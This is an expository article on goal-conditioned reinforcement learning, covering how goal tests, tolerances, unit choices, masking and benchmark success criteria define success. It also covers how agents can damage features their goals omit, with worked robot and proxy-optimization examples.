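# Goal representations and distance metrics in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

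## How a goal representation defines success

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a single agent learns to reach many different targets and receives the current target as part of its input. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns one task at a time by trying out actions, a reward function scores the results, and training shifts the agent's behaviour towards whatever scored well. A robot arm trained that way to push a box to one corner of a table needs a new reward function and more training to push it to the opposite corner. A goal-conditioned arm receives the corner as an input, so one trained network can push the box anywhere on the table. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) explains that this approach is attractive because any state of the world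 defines a task when treated as a goal, so nobody has to design a separate reward for each task.

A goal representation is the form in which the target is given to the agent and its reward function. It might be a few coordinates, a photograph or a vector from a neural network. The choice of representation determines which features of the world must match the target at the end and which can be in any state.

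A state s describes the world at one moment. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) represents the state of a simulated robot arm by the angles and velocities of all its joints and the positions, rotations and velocities of every object. At each step the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), gives the probability of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The agent is trained to maximize its expected return, which is the sum of these discounted rewards.

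Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, presented an algorithm that learns to reach many goals, which can change while the agent is at work. She showed that it outperformed Q-learning, a standard method that doesn't use what the goals have in common. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained one network V(s, g) to estimate the return available from any state under any goal, including goals absent from training. They set aside the "thorny issue" of where goals come from and how to represent them, and in most of their experiments a goal was a state.

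### The goal test and its success set

A goal test is the rule that declares a goal reached. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave it a compact form. A function φ projects the state into a goal space, a distance d compares the result with the goal g, and the test passes when

d(φ(s), g) ≤ ε.

The tolerance ε is the largest distance that still counts as success. The states that pass form the success set, S_g = {s : d(φ(s), g) ≤ ε}. A goal therefore defines a set of states even when the person who wrote it had a single state in mind, and the set includes every state that φ and ε do not rule out.

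The size of the success set depends mostly on φ. With φ(s) = s and ε = 0, the set contains one state. Andrychowicz and colleagues give a simple example of a larger set, in which states are points (x, y) in a plane and the goal fixes only x, so the success set is an entire vertical line. *A tale of two goals* (2025) mentions a goal that specifies a robot's centre of mass but not its limbs. Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2023), in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal directly as a set of desirable states. When states are continuous, they count any state within a threshold distance of the nearest member as a success.

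A feature is free if it can change without taking the state out of the success set. This happens most obviously when φ drops the feature. If φ returns only the position of a mug, the distance to the goal is the same whether a nearby vase is whole or broken.

The success test can also fail to constrain a feature that φ includes. Suppose φ returns the mug's position in metres and a number that is w when the vase is intact and 0 when it is broken. Let d be Euclidean distance, let the goal include an intact vase, and let the tolerance ε be 0.05. With w = 1, a broken vase adds a distance of 1, twenty times the tolerance, so the test fails wherever the mug is. With w = 0.01, a broken vase adds only 0.01, and the test passes if the mug is within √(0.05² − 0.01²) ≈ 0.049 metres of its target. Breaking the vase therefore reduces the permitted position error by only about one millimetre. More generally,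 if a feature has weight w and can change by at most R, changing that feature alone cannot make the test fail when wR ≤ ε.

Small weights do add up, though slowly. In a room with many such vases, 25 broken ones give a distance of √25 × 0.01 = 0.05, which still passes if the mug stands exactly on its mark. A twenty-sixth puts the distance over the tolerance. A feature with too little weight is harder to find than a dropped one, which is missing from the list of things that φ returns. Somebody has to measure distances to discover that the underweighted feature makes no difference.

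Users often want a goal to leave some features free, so that a robot, for example, does not fail because a curtain has moved. But if the user cares about a free feature, the agent can pass the test and still cause a side effect, meaning a change that the task did not require and the user would not want.

Success also depends on when the test applies. Florensa and colleagues end the episode, a single attempt at the task, as soon as the agent enters the success set. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019) counts a goal as achieved only if the agent is at the goal when the episode ends. In the pole-balancing example from *A tale of two goals*, the agent has to reach the goal state and hold it until time runs out.

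### Reward, benchmark and policy input

A system can use a goal representation in three places, which are easy to overlook because the letter g tends to stand for the goal in all of them. The first is the reward or, for an agent that plans ahead, the cost by which it ranks its plans. The second is the success test that a benchmark uses to score the finished agent, and the third is the policy's input. In the experiments of Andrychowicz and colleagues, the reward and the policy's input represent the goal in nearly the same way. The reward compares the object's position with a target position, and the policy receives that same target, measured from the robot's gripper.

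*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories without further interaction. Its policies receive a full state as their goal, and several of its learning algorithms use a reward of 0 for an exact match with that state and −1 otherwise. The benchmark's success test is much looser. For tasks in which an arm moves cubes, it measures only the distance between each cube and its goal position, ignoring the arm's pose and the cubes' orientation. For walking robots, it checks the robot's location and ignores its joints. A policy trained with the exact-match reward can therefore get a perfect score on the benchmark without ever reaching an exact match.

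*Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) changes only the policy's input, replacing the goal state with a learned vector. The training reward still requires an exact match with the full goal state, and evaluation uses the benchmark's own tasks, which score success by the positions of a few objects. The system therefore represents the same goal in three different ways.

The effect of omitting the vase depends on whether it is missing from the reward, the policy's input or the benchmark. If the reward omits it, training gives the agent no incentive to keep the vase whole, even if the policy's input shows it intact. If only the input omits it, the policy receives identical inputs for "mug on shelf, vase whole" and "mug on shelf, vase broken" and must act the same way for both. Training then favours the behaviour that does best on average over the goals sharing that input, so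 if nearly all of them had intact vases, the policy may well avoid breaking the vase anyway. If only the benchmark omits it, the agent's behaviour doesn't change, but researchers can't tell from the success rate how many vases it broke, because that rate is evidence only about the features in the success test.

### The cost of each step, and hindsight relabelling

A usual reward for reaching goals is −1 at every step until the goal test passes and 0 from then on. A policy that needs d steps then has the return −(1 − γ^d)/(1 − γ), as Park and colleagues derive for worlds without chance. With γ = 0.99 this comes to −5.85 for 6 steps and −11.36 for 12. Since every extra step lowers the return, the best policy takes the shortest route into the success set. (The length of that route is the temporal distance from the state to the goal.)

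Some rewards do not favor shorter routes. Florensa and colleagues give a reward of 1 on arrival and do not discount, so the return equals the probability of reaching the success set within a time limit of T steps. Under this reward, a 6-step route and a 12-step route are equally good if T is at least 12. The success set determines which shortcuts the agent may take, and a step penalty or discount gives it a reason to take them.

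Until the agent first succeeds, both rewards give it nothing to learn from. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a string of n bits, where each action flips one bit and the reward is −1 until the string matches a random target. At n = 40 there are about a trillion possible strings, and an untrained agent will in practice never reach the target. Their remedy is hindsight relabelling, which trains the agent on a past trajectory as if a state reached in that trajectory had been the goal.

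1. The agent pursues a goal g and ends in some state s_T, usually the wrong one.
2. The algorithm stores the trajectory with its original goal, and again with g replaced by φ(s_T), the goal that the final state happens to satisfy.
3. It recomputes the rewards for the new goal, so that the failed attempt at g becomes a successful attempt at φ(s_T).
4. A learning method that accepts data from other policies trains on both copies.

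The substitution is legitimate because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the world responds to them. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* credits Kaelbling with first showing that data collected for one goal can be used for any other, provided the reward function is known. On the bit strings, a standard deep learning agent solved strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it.

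*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists two assumptions behind its method: a binary reward for each goal, and a function that maps each state to the unique goal it achieves. This function is φ, so relabelling omits whatever φ omits. Suppose the robot breaks the vase and drops the mug on the floor. If φ returns the mug's position, the relabelled goal is "mug at this spot on the floor", and the trajectory enters the training data as a success with no record of the broken vase. If φ returns the full state, the relabelled goal includes the broken vase, and the agent learns from the episode how to reach states with a broken vase. This does no harm as long as the goals it later receives specify an intact vase.

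*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* trains a policy without rewards by having it imitate its own relabelled trajectories. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, object that this discards what a failed trajectory could teach about the agent's original goal. Their method evaluates each trajectory against both the relabelled goal and the original. The objection does not apply to hindsight experience replay, which also keeps the original goal in the data.

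Relabelling also helps explain how an agent can be trained on an exact-match reward when states consist of real numbers. Two states that arise separately will almost never be exactly equal, so Zhang and colleagues consider exact equality usually inappropriate in continuous spaces. But a goal copied from the data matches the recorded state it came from. Park and colleagues draw training goals from a mixture that can include the current state, later states of the same trajectory and random states from the dataset, and the match is exact whenever the current state is drawn. A robot acting in the world will almost never reach a goal state exactly, so its success test needs a tolerance.

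### A mug, a vase, a lamp and a clock

We can compare representations by calculation in a small example. A robot has to bring a mug to a shelf. At the start, a vase is whole and a lamp is off, and the user wants both to stay that way.

- The direct route takes 6 steps and breaks the vase, which nobody can mend.
- The middle route takes 8 steps and switches on the lamp. Switching it off again takes 2 more steps.
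- The detour takes 12 steps and changes nothing else.

The robot ends in the same pose on every route, and nothing happens by chance. A clock on the wall shows the date and time, which the robot's actions cannot influence. Such features are called exogenous.

Under the strictest test, φ(s) = s and ε = 0, the robot succeeds only if the room is exactly as it was at the start, except that the mug is on the shelf and the robot stands beside it. Because the clock is part of the state, the goal includes the starting time, which has passed by the time the mug arrives, so no route ever succeeds. Every policy receives −1 at every step, for a return of −1/(1 − γ) = −100 at γ = 0.99. The detour and the route through the vase therefore have equal returns, as they would if the test required nothing to match. If the goal had shown a later time, the robot could have put the room in order and waited. Raising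 ε enough to allow for the clock's change would help only if a broken vase still counted for more than that change, which again depends on the weights.

Now let φ drop the clock and keep everything else. The routes separate:

| Plan | Steps | Vase at the end | Lamp at the end | Exact test without the clock | Return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 6 | broken | off | fails for good | −100 |
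| Middle route, lamp left on | 8 | whole | on | fails while the lamp is on | −100 |
| Middle route, lamp switched off | 10 | whole | off | passes | −9.56 |
| Detour | 12 | whole | off | passes | −11.36 |

The best plan, at 10 steps, is to take the middle route and then switch off the lamp. The vase survives, and the room ends up as the user asked. But the robot disturbed the lamp and then restored it, when a plan 2 steps longer would have left it alone. It would do the same for any disturbance on the middle route that it could undo in fewer than 4 steps, since 8 plus the repair would still be less than 12. If the light woke someone who fell asleep again before the robot finished, the final state would still match the goal.

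The vase is safe only because the damage lasts. Suppose a cupboard held an identical vase, the robot could clear up the pieces and set out the replacement in 3 steps, and the state description included neither the cupboard nor the pieces. The direct route would then take 9 steps in total and become the best plan. No φ that takes a single state as its input can prevent this, because the test d(φ(s), g) ≤ ε compares one state with the goal and so gives the same result for any two trajectories that end in the same state.

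## Goals given as a few coordinates

Many robots in goal-conditioned research receive their goal as a short list of numbers, usually an object's target position. Such a list is easy to write and interpret, and it does not constrain the rest of the environment.

### Three numbers for a box

Andrychowicz and colleagues set the pattern in 2017 with three tasks for a simulated Fetch robot arm. In the pushing task, the arm moves a box across a table with its fingers locked. In the sliding task, it hits a puck so that the puck comes to rest at a target beyond the arm's reach. In pick-and-place, it lifts a box to a target in the air. From the full state of the arm and the object, their mapping to goals, which they write m(s) and which plays the role of φ, keeps only the three numbers of the object's position, s_object. The goal test is

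|g − s_object| ≤ ε.

An episode of pushing or pick-and-place succeeded if the object finished less than 7 cm from the target. For sliding, the limit was 20 cm. These tolerances are large relative to the areas where the targets lay. Pushing targets lay in a square 30 cm on a side, and a circle with a 7 cm radius covers about 17% of it. Sliding targets lay in a square 60 cm on a side, and a circle with a 20 cm radius covers about 35% of it.

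The trained arm moved the box by a mixture of pushing and rolling. Rolling was not penalized because the goal did not specify the box's rotation. Under the same kind of goal, rolling a full mug across the table would also count as success, even though the mug would spill.

In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) turned these tasks into a public benchmark and tightened the tolerance to 5 cm for all of them. They added a task in which the gripper itself must reach a point, and several tasks for a simulated Shadow Dexterous Hand, a robot hand with 24 joints. At every step, their software gives the agent an observation, a "desired goal" and an "achieved goal", which is the output of φ for the current state. Comparing the achieved goal with the observation shows which observed features the goal leaves out.

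| Task | Goal | Passes when the error is | Can be in any state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing (2017) | box position | under 7 cm | box rotation, arm pose |
| Sliding (2017) | puck position | under 20 cm | puck rotation, arm pose |
| Pick-and-place (2017) | box position | under 7 cm | box rotation, arm pose |
| The same three tasks (2018) | object position | within 5 cm | object rotation, arm pose |
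| Fingertip reaching (2018) | positions of five fingertips | under 1 cm on average | any joint angles that give those positions |
| Turning and placing a block in the hand (2018) | block position and rotation | under 1 cm and under 0.1 rad | hand pose |
| Turning and placing a pen in the hand (2018) | pen position and rotation | under 5 cm and under 0.1 rad | hand pose, the pen's spin about its long axis |

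None of the goals in the table specify velocities. Some of the omissions are sensible, since few users care how far a pen has turned about its own axis. The fingertip task averages the error over all five fingertips, so a goal can count as reached when four are exactly in place and the fifth is almost 5 cm off.

Each of these tasks has at most one object, so the robot has nothing else to damage. If the table also held a vase, the same goals would not constrain what happens to it.

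A simulator can supply a box's coordinates directly, but a real robot has to estimate them. When Andrychowicz and colleagues moved their pick-and-place policy to a physical arm, a separate neural network estimated the box's position from camera images. The policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. After they retrained it with random errors of about 1 cm added to its observations, it succeeded in all 5.

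### Benchmarks in current use

Researchers still use the 2018 tasks. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) tests its method on eight simulated tasks for the Fetch arm and the Shadow hand. But the Fetch tasks are short. According to Park and colleagues, the longest takes about 50 steps, compared with about 3,000 for the longest in OGBench, and most require only one simple behaviour, such as a single pick-and-place.

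OGBench is now a common choice for offline learning. For agents that collect their own data, Bortkiewicz and colleagues offer JaxGCRL, a set of eight simulated tasks whose goals are target locations for the robot or an object. In one task, a four-legged robot has to push a box out of its way to reach its target, and pushing the box in the wrong direction makes the task unsolvable. The box's final position doesn't matter as long as the box doesn't block the route.

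OGBench supplies each goal as a full state but scores the agent on only a few features, such as the robot's location in a maze. In a task where a four-legged robot dribbles a football, only the ball's location counts.

Two variants of the benchmark use this short list outside the success test. In the "oracle representation" variant, the policy's goal input contains only the features that the success test checks, such as the x and y position in a maze or the positions of the cubes on a table. In the single-task variant, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses for all its experiments, the reward depends on the list. The agent loses one point per step for each unfinished subtask, such as a button in the wrong state.

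*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) used oracle goals to keep the difficulty of learning a goal representation out of its study of how offline methods improve with more data. All the methods compared used the same kind of goal, so the results don't show how much the oracle goals helped. The original benchmark doesn't report results for the oracle variant either. The 2025 experiments do show that a short goal isn't enough on the hardest tasks. Four standard methods failed completely at arranging eight cubes, even with a billion recorded steps to learn from.

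Some indirect evidence suggests that the policy's goal input matters less than one might expect, at least in mazes. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) described each goal by its step distances from a set of landmarks and then corrupted those distances. In one large maze, average success under sixteen kinds and degrees of corruption stayed within 7.6 percentage points of success with exact distances. Adding a richer encoding of the robot's own position raised one algorithm's success in that maze from 32% to 84%. The goal codes were not bare coordinates, so the effect of oracle goals remains open.

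A short list in the success test can also make a task too easy. Several research groups now use OGBench's single-cube task to test agents that plan from camera images, with goals a fixed number of steps away. The test passes when the cube is within 4 cm of its target. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) therefore reports each success rate s twice, once as it stands and once corrected for f, the success rate of doing nothing:

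corrected score = 100 × (s − f)/(100 − f).

We can calculate f, the percentage of goals that an arm passes without moving, from a planner's raw and corrected scores. For goals 25 steps away, one planner has a raw score of 74.0 and a corrected score of 40.9, so f is about 56. For goals 100 steps away, the same calculation gives about 45. These values are probably high because many goals leave the cube roughly where it already is. The arm would have to move to match the goal state, but its pose isn't scored.

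*LeWAM* (2026) instead changes the test for its short-range version of the task, requiring both the gripper and the cube to be within 4 cm of their goal positions. This cuts the success rate achievable without skill to 2.7%. The test still ignores the cube's orientation, so a cube lying on the wrong side can pass. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) keeps the cube-only test, so a success rate on "Cube" measures different things in the two papers.

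### Metres, radians and the exchange rate between errors

When a goal contains more than one kind of quantity, a single Euclidean distance sets an exchange rate between errors, and the units determine that rate. Suppose a goal fixes the position of a mug along a shelf and the angle of its handle. If x is the position error and θ the angle error, the test is √(x² + θ²) ≤ ε. A programmer who wants the mug within 5 cm of its mark could write this test in three ways:

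| Units | ε | Largest position error with the right angle | Largest angle error with the right position |
|---|---|---|---|
| metres and radians | 0.05 | 5 cm | 0.05 rad, about 2.9° |
| centimetres and radians | 5 | 5 cm | no limit |
| metres and degrees | 0.05 | 5 cm | 0.05° |

All three tests treat errors in position alone the same way. In the second, the angle error is at most π ≈ 3.14, which is less than the tolerance of 5, so the test barely limits the angle. A mug facing backwards passes if it is within √(5² − 3.14²) ≈ 3.9 cm of its mark. The third test rejects a handle that is a tenth of a degree off. A programmer who switched the position and tolerance from centimetres to metres but left the angle in radians would reduce the allowed angle error to about 2.9°, perhaps without noticing.

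The simplest remedy is to set a separate tolerance for each kind of quantity. Plappert and colleagues did this for the robot hand, where the block's position must be within 1 cm of the goal and its rotation within 0.1 rad. A position error then doesn't reduce the rotation error allowed, and changing units doesn't affect which states count as reaching the goal, as long as the tolerances are converted too.

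Planning research often uses a mixed version in PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block across a plane. The test in *AnyGoal* (2026) combines the positions of the agent and the block into one list of four numbers, whose error must be under 20 pixels. The block's angle has its own limit of π/9, or 20°. If the angle error in radians were instead a fifth number in the list, it would hardly count, since even a block facing the opposite way would reduce the permitted position error only from 20 pixels to about 19.75.

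The error allowed in each position still depends on the error in the other. If the agent stops exactly on its target, the block can be almost 20 pixels off, but if the agent is 19 pixels off, the block has to be within √(20² − 19²) ≈ 6.2 pixels of its own target. A user who cared only about the block would find this dependence odd.

A yes-or-no test of whether the goal has been reached can use a separate tolerance for each kind of error. A reward that measures progress towards the goal usually has to combine all the errors into one number, which requires choosing how much weight to give each. Plappert and colleagues found that, with hindsight relabelling, the yes-or-no reward worked better than the progress reward, significantly so on the hand tasks. They think one reason is that the progress reward is harder for a network to predict, because it combines a distance between positions with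 a difference between rotations.

Mixed units can't be the whole explanation. Andrychowicz and colleagues had earlier tried progress rewards on goals that contained only a position, and the agent solved none of their three tasks with any version of the reward. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box. They suggest that such a reward discourages exploration by penalizing clumsy early attempts, which move the box the wrong way.

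### Masking part of a goal

A short goal can also be made shorter during training. Eppe, Magg and Wermter (2018), in *Curriculum goal masking for continuous deep reinforcement learning*, start with goals that are too hard for an untrained arm and drop some of the coordinates. A mask m is a list of ones and zeros, one for each coordinate of the goal g. At step t, the masked goal is

g_t^m = g ⊙ m + o_t ⊙ (1 − m),

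where ⊙ multiplies the lists element by element and o_t holds the current values of the same coordinates. A coordinate with a 1 keeps its target, while a coordinate with a 0 takes whatever value it has at that moment.

Suppose the target for a box is (0.40, 0.10, 0.30) in metres and the mask is (1, 1, 0). If the box is now at (0.25, 0.05, 0.02), the masked goal uses its current height and is (0.40, 0.10, 0.02). If the arm raises the box to a height of 0.05, the third number of the goal also becomes 0.05. The error in height is always zero, so a masked element is a free feature. Eppe and colleagues also tried setting masked elements to zero in both the goal and the observation, but this worked less well.

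The method prefers masks that give goals of a chosen difficulty:

1. For each coordinate, it records how often the arm has recently reached the target value.
2. It estimates the success chance c_m of a mask by multiplying the rates of the unmasked coordinates. With rates of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.25 for x, y and height, the full goal has an estimated chance of 0.16, and masking the height raises it to 0.64.
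3. It draws masks at random, favouring those whose c_m is close to a target c_g.

(The paper gives the probability of drawing a mask as proportional to |c_m − c_g|^κ, with κ at 1 or more. That would favour the masks furthest from the target, contrary to the paper's own description, so the formula is probably a misprint.)

The multiplication in step 2 assumes that success on one coordinate doesn't depend on success on the others. For goals that included the height, the estimates were well above the success rates during training. Eppe and colleagues attribute this gap to the random actions the arm takes to explore. The estimates and the actual rates still rose and fell together, which may be enough for choosing masks.

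They tested masking on pushing and pick-and-place with a simulated Fetch arm. On pick-and-place, the median run without masking never succeeded, even with hindsight relabelling. With masking, the median run learned the task in about 170 epochs (rounds of training), or about 20 if it also used relabelling. On pushing, masking shortened training from about 110 epochs to 70 without relabelling, but slightly slowed learning with relabelling. Target chances between 10% and 40% worked best.

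The large gain on pick-and-place is probably real, but its size may be overstated. Eppe and colleagues tried 18 combinations of c_g and κ, then compared the best one against a baseline without masking on the same task, with as few as five runs for each setting.

The value given to a masked element determines whether side effects on that element can make the goal test fail. Suppose the goal vector contains the mug's position and the vase's condition, and a mask removes the vase. The vase's element then takes its current value, so if the robot breaks the vase, the masked goal contains a broken vase and the test still passes. If the element instead took its value from the start of the episode, the goal would contain a whole vase, and breaking it would make the test fail.

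### The mug's position as the goal

Suppose the robot's goal is a position on the shelf for the mug. The robot succeeds when the mug is within 5 cm of that position, the tolerance used in the 2018 Fetch tasks. It then receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a route of t steps has a discounted return of 0.95^t.

| Route | Steps | Vase | Lamp | Goal test | Discounted value |
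|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | broken | off | passes | 0.735 |
| Middle | 8 | whole | on | passes | 0.663 |
| Detour | 12 | whole | off | passes | 0.540 |

All three routes pass the goal test, and the robot takes the direct one, breaking the vase. The routes rank in the same order for any discount factor between 0 and 1. A benchmark with this goal test would record a 100% success rate.

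Even the mug is only partly constrained. The goal doesn't include its rotation, so the robot could deliver it upside down and spill its contents. The robot could also meet the goal by holding the mug 4 cm above the shelf.

We can add the vase's condition to the goal, with its own tolerance so that a broken vase always fails. The direct route is then worth 0, so the robot takes the middle route and leaves the lamp on. If we add the lamp too, the best plan is again to take the middle route and then switch the lamp off, which is worth 0.95^10 ≈ 0.599. Each new coordinate protects only the feature it describes. Whoever writes the goal has to think of each feature in advance, which for the lamp means noticing that one of the routes turns it on.

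## What happens to features the goal leaves out

A robot whose goal mentions only a mug could break vases and still succeed, but it will leave most of them alone. Whether it damages a feature the goal leaves out depends on what it gains or loses by doing so.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that has to move a box across a room. If the robot receives reward only for moving the box, and a vase of water stands in its path, it will probably knock the vase over. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalize breaking it, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and listing every such possibility may not be feasible. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest, and the agent may then cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. Amodei and colleagues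 expect side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing state of a room or an office may already reflect what people want.

### Obstacles, means and accidents

A free feature is an obstacle if sparing it makes the agent do worse at its task. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give the example of an agent that breaks furniture to cross a room as quickly as possible. One of their two test environments comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated worlds for safety research. An agent heading for a goal square can push a crate into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it. An obstacle can also lie outside the agent's path. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe a self-driving car that splashes people on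 the pavement because slowing down for puddles would take more time.

The agent can use other features to reach its goal. A robot that can't quite reach a high shelf might stand on the user's books. It would even fetch them from another room if that saved time overall, whereas it has no reason to seek out an obstacle.

Some damage happens by accident. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot that may slip while pushing a box and scratch the wall, perhaps in 20% of slips. Suppose a route beside the wall saves one step, but the robot slips on one in ten trips along it and so scratches the wall on about 2% of trips. If recovering from a slip takes 3 steps, slipping adds 0.3 steps per trip on average, so the route is still worth taking. If recovery took 12 steps, slipping would add 1.2 steps and the robot would avoid the wall, which would protect the paint even though the calculation doesn't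 include it.

None of these features affects the reward, so what happens to them depends on which route to the goal is fastest or has the smallest penalty. A penalty for each step makes a robot break a vase in its path, but the same penalty keeps it from breaking a vase on a far windowsill, since going there would take extra steps. If two routes are equally fast, they earn the same reward, and details of training determine which one the robot takes.

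Damage that stops the agent from finishing its task is relatively easy to notice. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that side effects that don't affect the task are typically hard to identify at design time. Changes to free features are, by definition, side effects of this kind unless they prevent the agent from reaching the goal.

### The omitted-attributes theorem

In some situations an agent can always gain by using up whatever its objective leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this case mathematically. A state is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), each measuring an attribute of the world that a human values. The human's utility U(s) increases with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with every attribute. No attribute i can fall below its lower bound b_i.

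The human can't describe all L attributes to the robot, so the human gives it a simplified objective, the proxy Ũ. This proxy depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L, and increases with each of those. The robot then changes the state with no time limit, and Ũ approaches the highest value any feasible state allows.

The first theorem says that if the state settles at some point s*, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound there. The proof is short:

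1. Suppose that an unmentioned attribute k is still above its lower bound at s*.
2. Lower it slightly. This frees some resources, because C increases with every attribute, and leaves the proxy unchanged.
3. Spend those resources on an attribute that the proxy mentions. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value.
4. So s* did not have the highest proxy value, and the robot would not have settled there.

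This doesn't yet show that the human is worse off, since the gains could outweigh the losses. The second theorem addresses this by requiring that, for every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u, ignoring the lower bounds, is compact, meaning it includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or bad. Under this condition, for every level u, every proxy and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a threshold B such that if b_k is below B, the robot eventually brings the human's utility down to u or lower. Conversely, if this guarantee holds for every proxy, the sets are compact.

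The proof uses the same exchange. The set of states worth at least u to the human is compact, so some state in it has the highest proxy value in the set. Moving a little more from attribute k to a mentioned attribute raises the proxy value further, if the lower bound allows it. The highest proxy values therefore lie outside the set, and a robot that approaches them has to leave it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. The human cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. In the best state each attribute is 5, for a utility of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and quality, those two rise to about 7.07 each, the other two fall to 0, and utility is about 14.1. (The example doesn't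 quite fit the theorem. A sum of squares increases with an attribute only while the attribute is positive, so the robot has no reason to push diversity below zero, and the loss is limited.)

### Two attributes with numbers

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a smaller example that does fit. The attributes are happiness x and beauty y, utility is x + y, and a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has x = y ≈ 3.32 and a utility of 6.64. Suppose that the world starts at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, and that the proxy is x alone. The robot then lowers y to its lower bound b and raises x to log₂(20 − 2^b). The result depends on b:

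| Lower bound of y | Final x | Final y | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| −2 | 4.30 | −2 | 2.30 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −100 | −95.68 |

x rises by less than 0.08 between the first row and the last, while y falls by 100. The robot makes this trade for a tiny gain in reward because the proxy gives y no value. Limiting the reward an agent can earn therefore doesn't limit the damage it will do to earn it.

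Neth argues that the second theorem shows only that optimizing a proxy makes things worse if some lower bound is low enough. If the lower bound is 0 and the world starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, the robot raises the human's utility to 4.25. The lower bound would have to be below about −0.26 for the human to lose. He also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, though proxies can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

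He proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum at the start and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. Together with the first theorem, this implies that the human ends up worse off. In the example, the condition holds from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2). It seems the better test in practice because it uses the actual starting state as the point of comparison. For an intact vase, it holds if the user would prefer the starting state to the best possible outcome with the vase broken.

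### Holding the rest still, or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. In one, the reward refers to the full state, and the robot must keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. The proxy is the human's utility with those values filled in, so it equals utility in every state the robot can reach, and raising it also raises utility. In the two-attribute example, a robot that holds y at 3 can raise x to log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58. Utility rises to 6.58, close to the best possible 6.64. They acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes, which penalties for side effects attempt to do.

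The other remedy is to update the proxy at regular intervals, but this alone guarantees nothing. In the worst case, the robot ruins an unmentioned attribute for a negligible gain before the human can react, so the safest choice is to switch the robot off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces an unmentioned attribute only as much as it must to improve the proxy. The human puts in the proxy the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources, a ratio they call sensitivity, and revises the choice as the world changes.

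In the example, sensitivity is proportional to 1/2^x for happiness (x) and 1/2^y for beauty (y). At (1, 3), happiness is four times as sensitive, so the human makes it the proxy, and the robot can use unused resources to raise it to 3, which increases utility from 4 to 6. At (3, 3), the two sensitivities are equal and the guarantee no longer holds, although utility could still rise to 6.64. To reach the best state, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the remedies so that each proxy includes the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot holds the others fixed.

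Neth objects that the human would need to know the sensitivity of every attribute in every state, which means measuring the utility that was too hard to measure to begin with. He prefers a looser rule: optimize the best proxy available, stop when things start getting worse, and look for a better one. This requires only a sense of whether life is improving, but he notes that harm can be delayed or have other causes. The agent must also let people switch it off.

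### An agent that stops at its goal

A goal test breaks the first theorem's proof at step 3. Once the test passes, spending more on a mentioned attribute doesn't raise the reward, so the agent has no use for resources taken from elsewhere. To see the difference, start the two-attribute world at (3, 3) again with a lower bound of 0, and compare three rewards:

| What the reward asks for | Final x | Final y | Utility |
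|---|---|---|---|
| x within 0.1 of 4 | 3.9 to 4.1 | 0 to 2.34 | 3.9 to 6.24 |
| x as close to 4 as possible | 4 | 0 to 2 | 4 to 6 |
| as much x as possible | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

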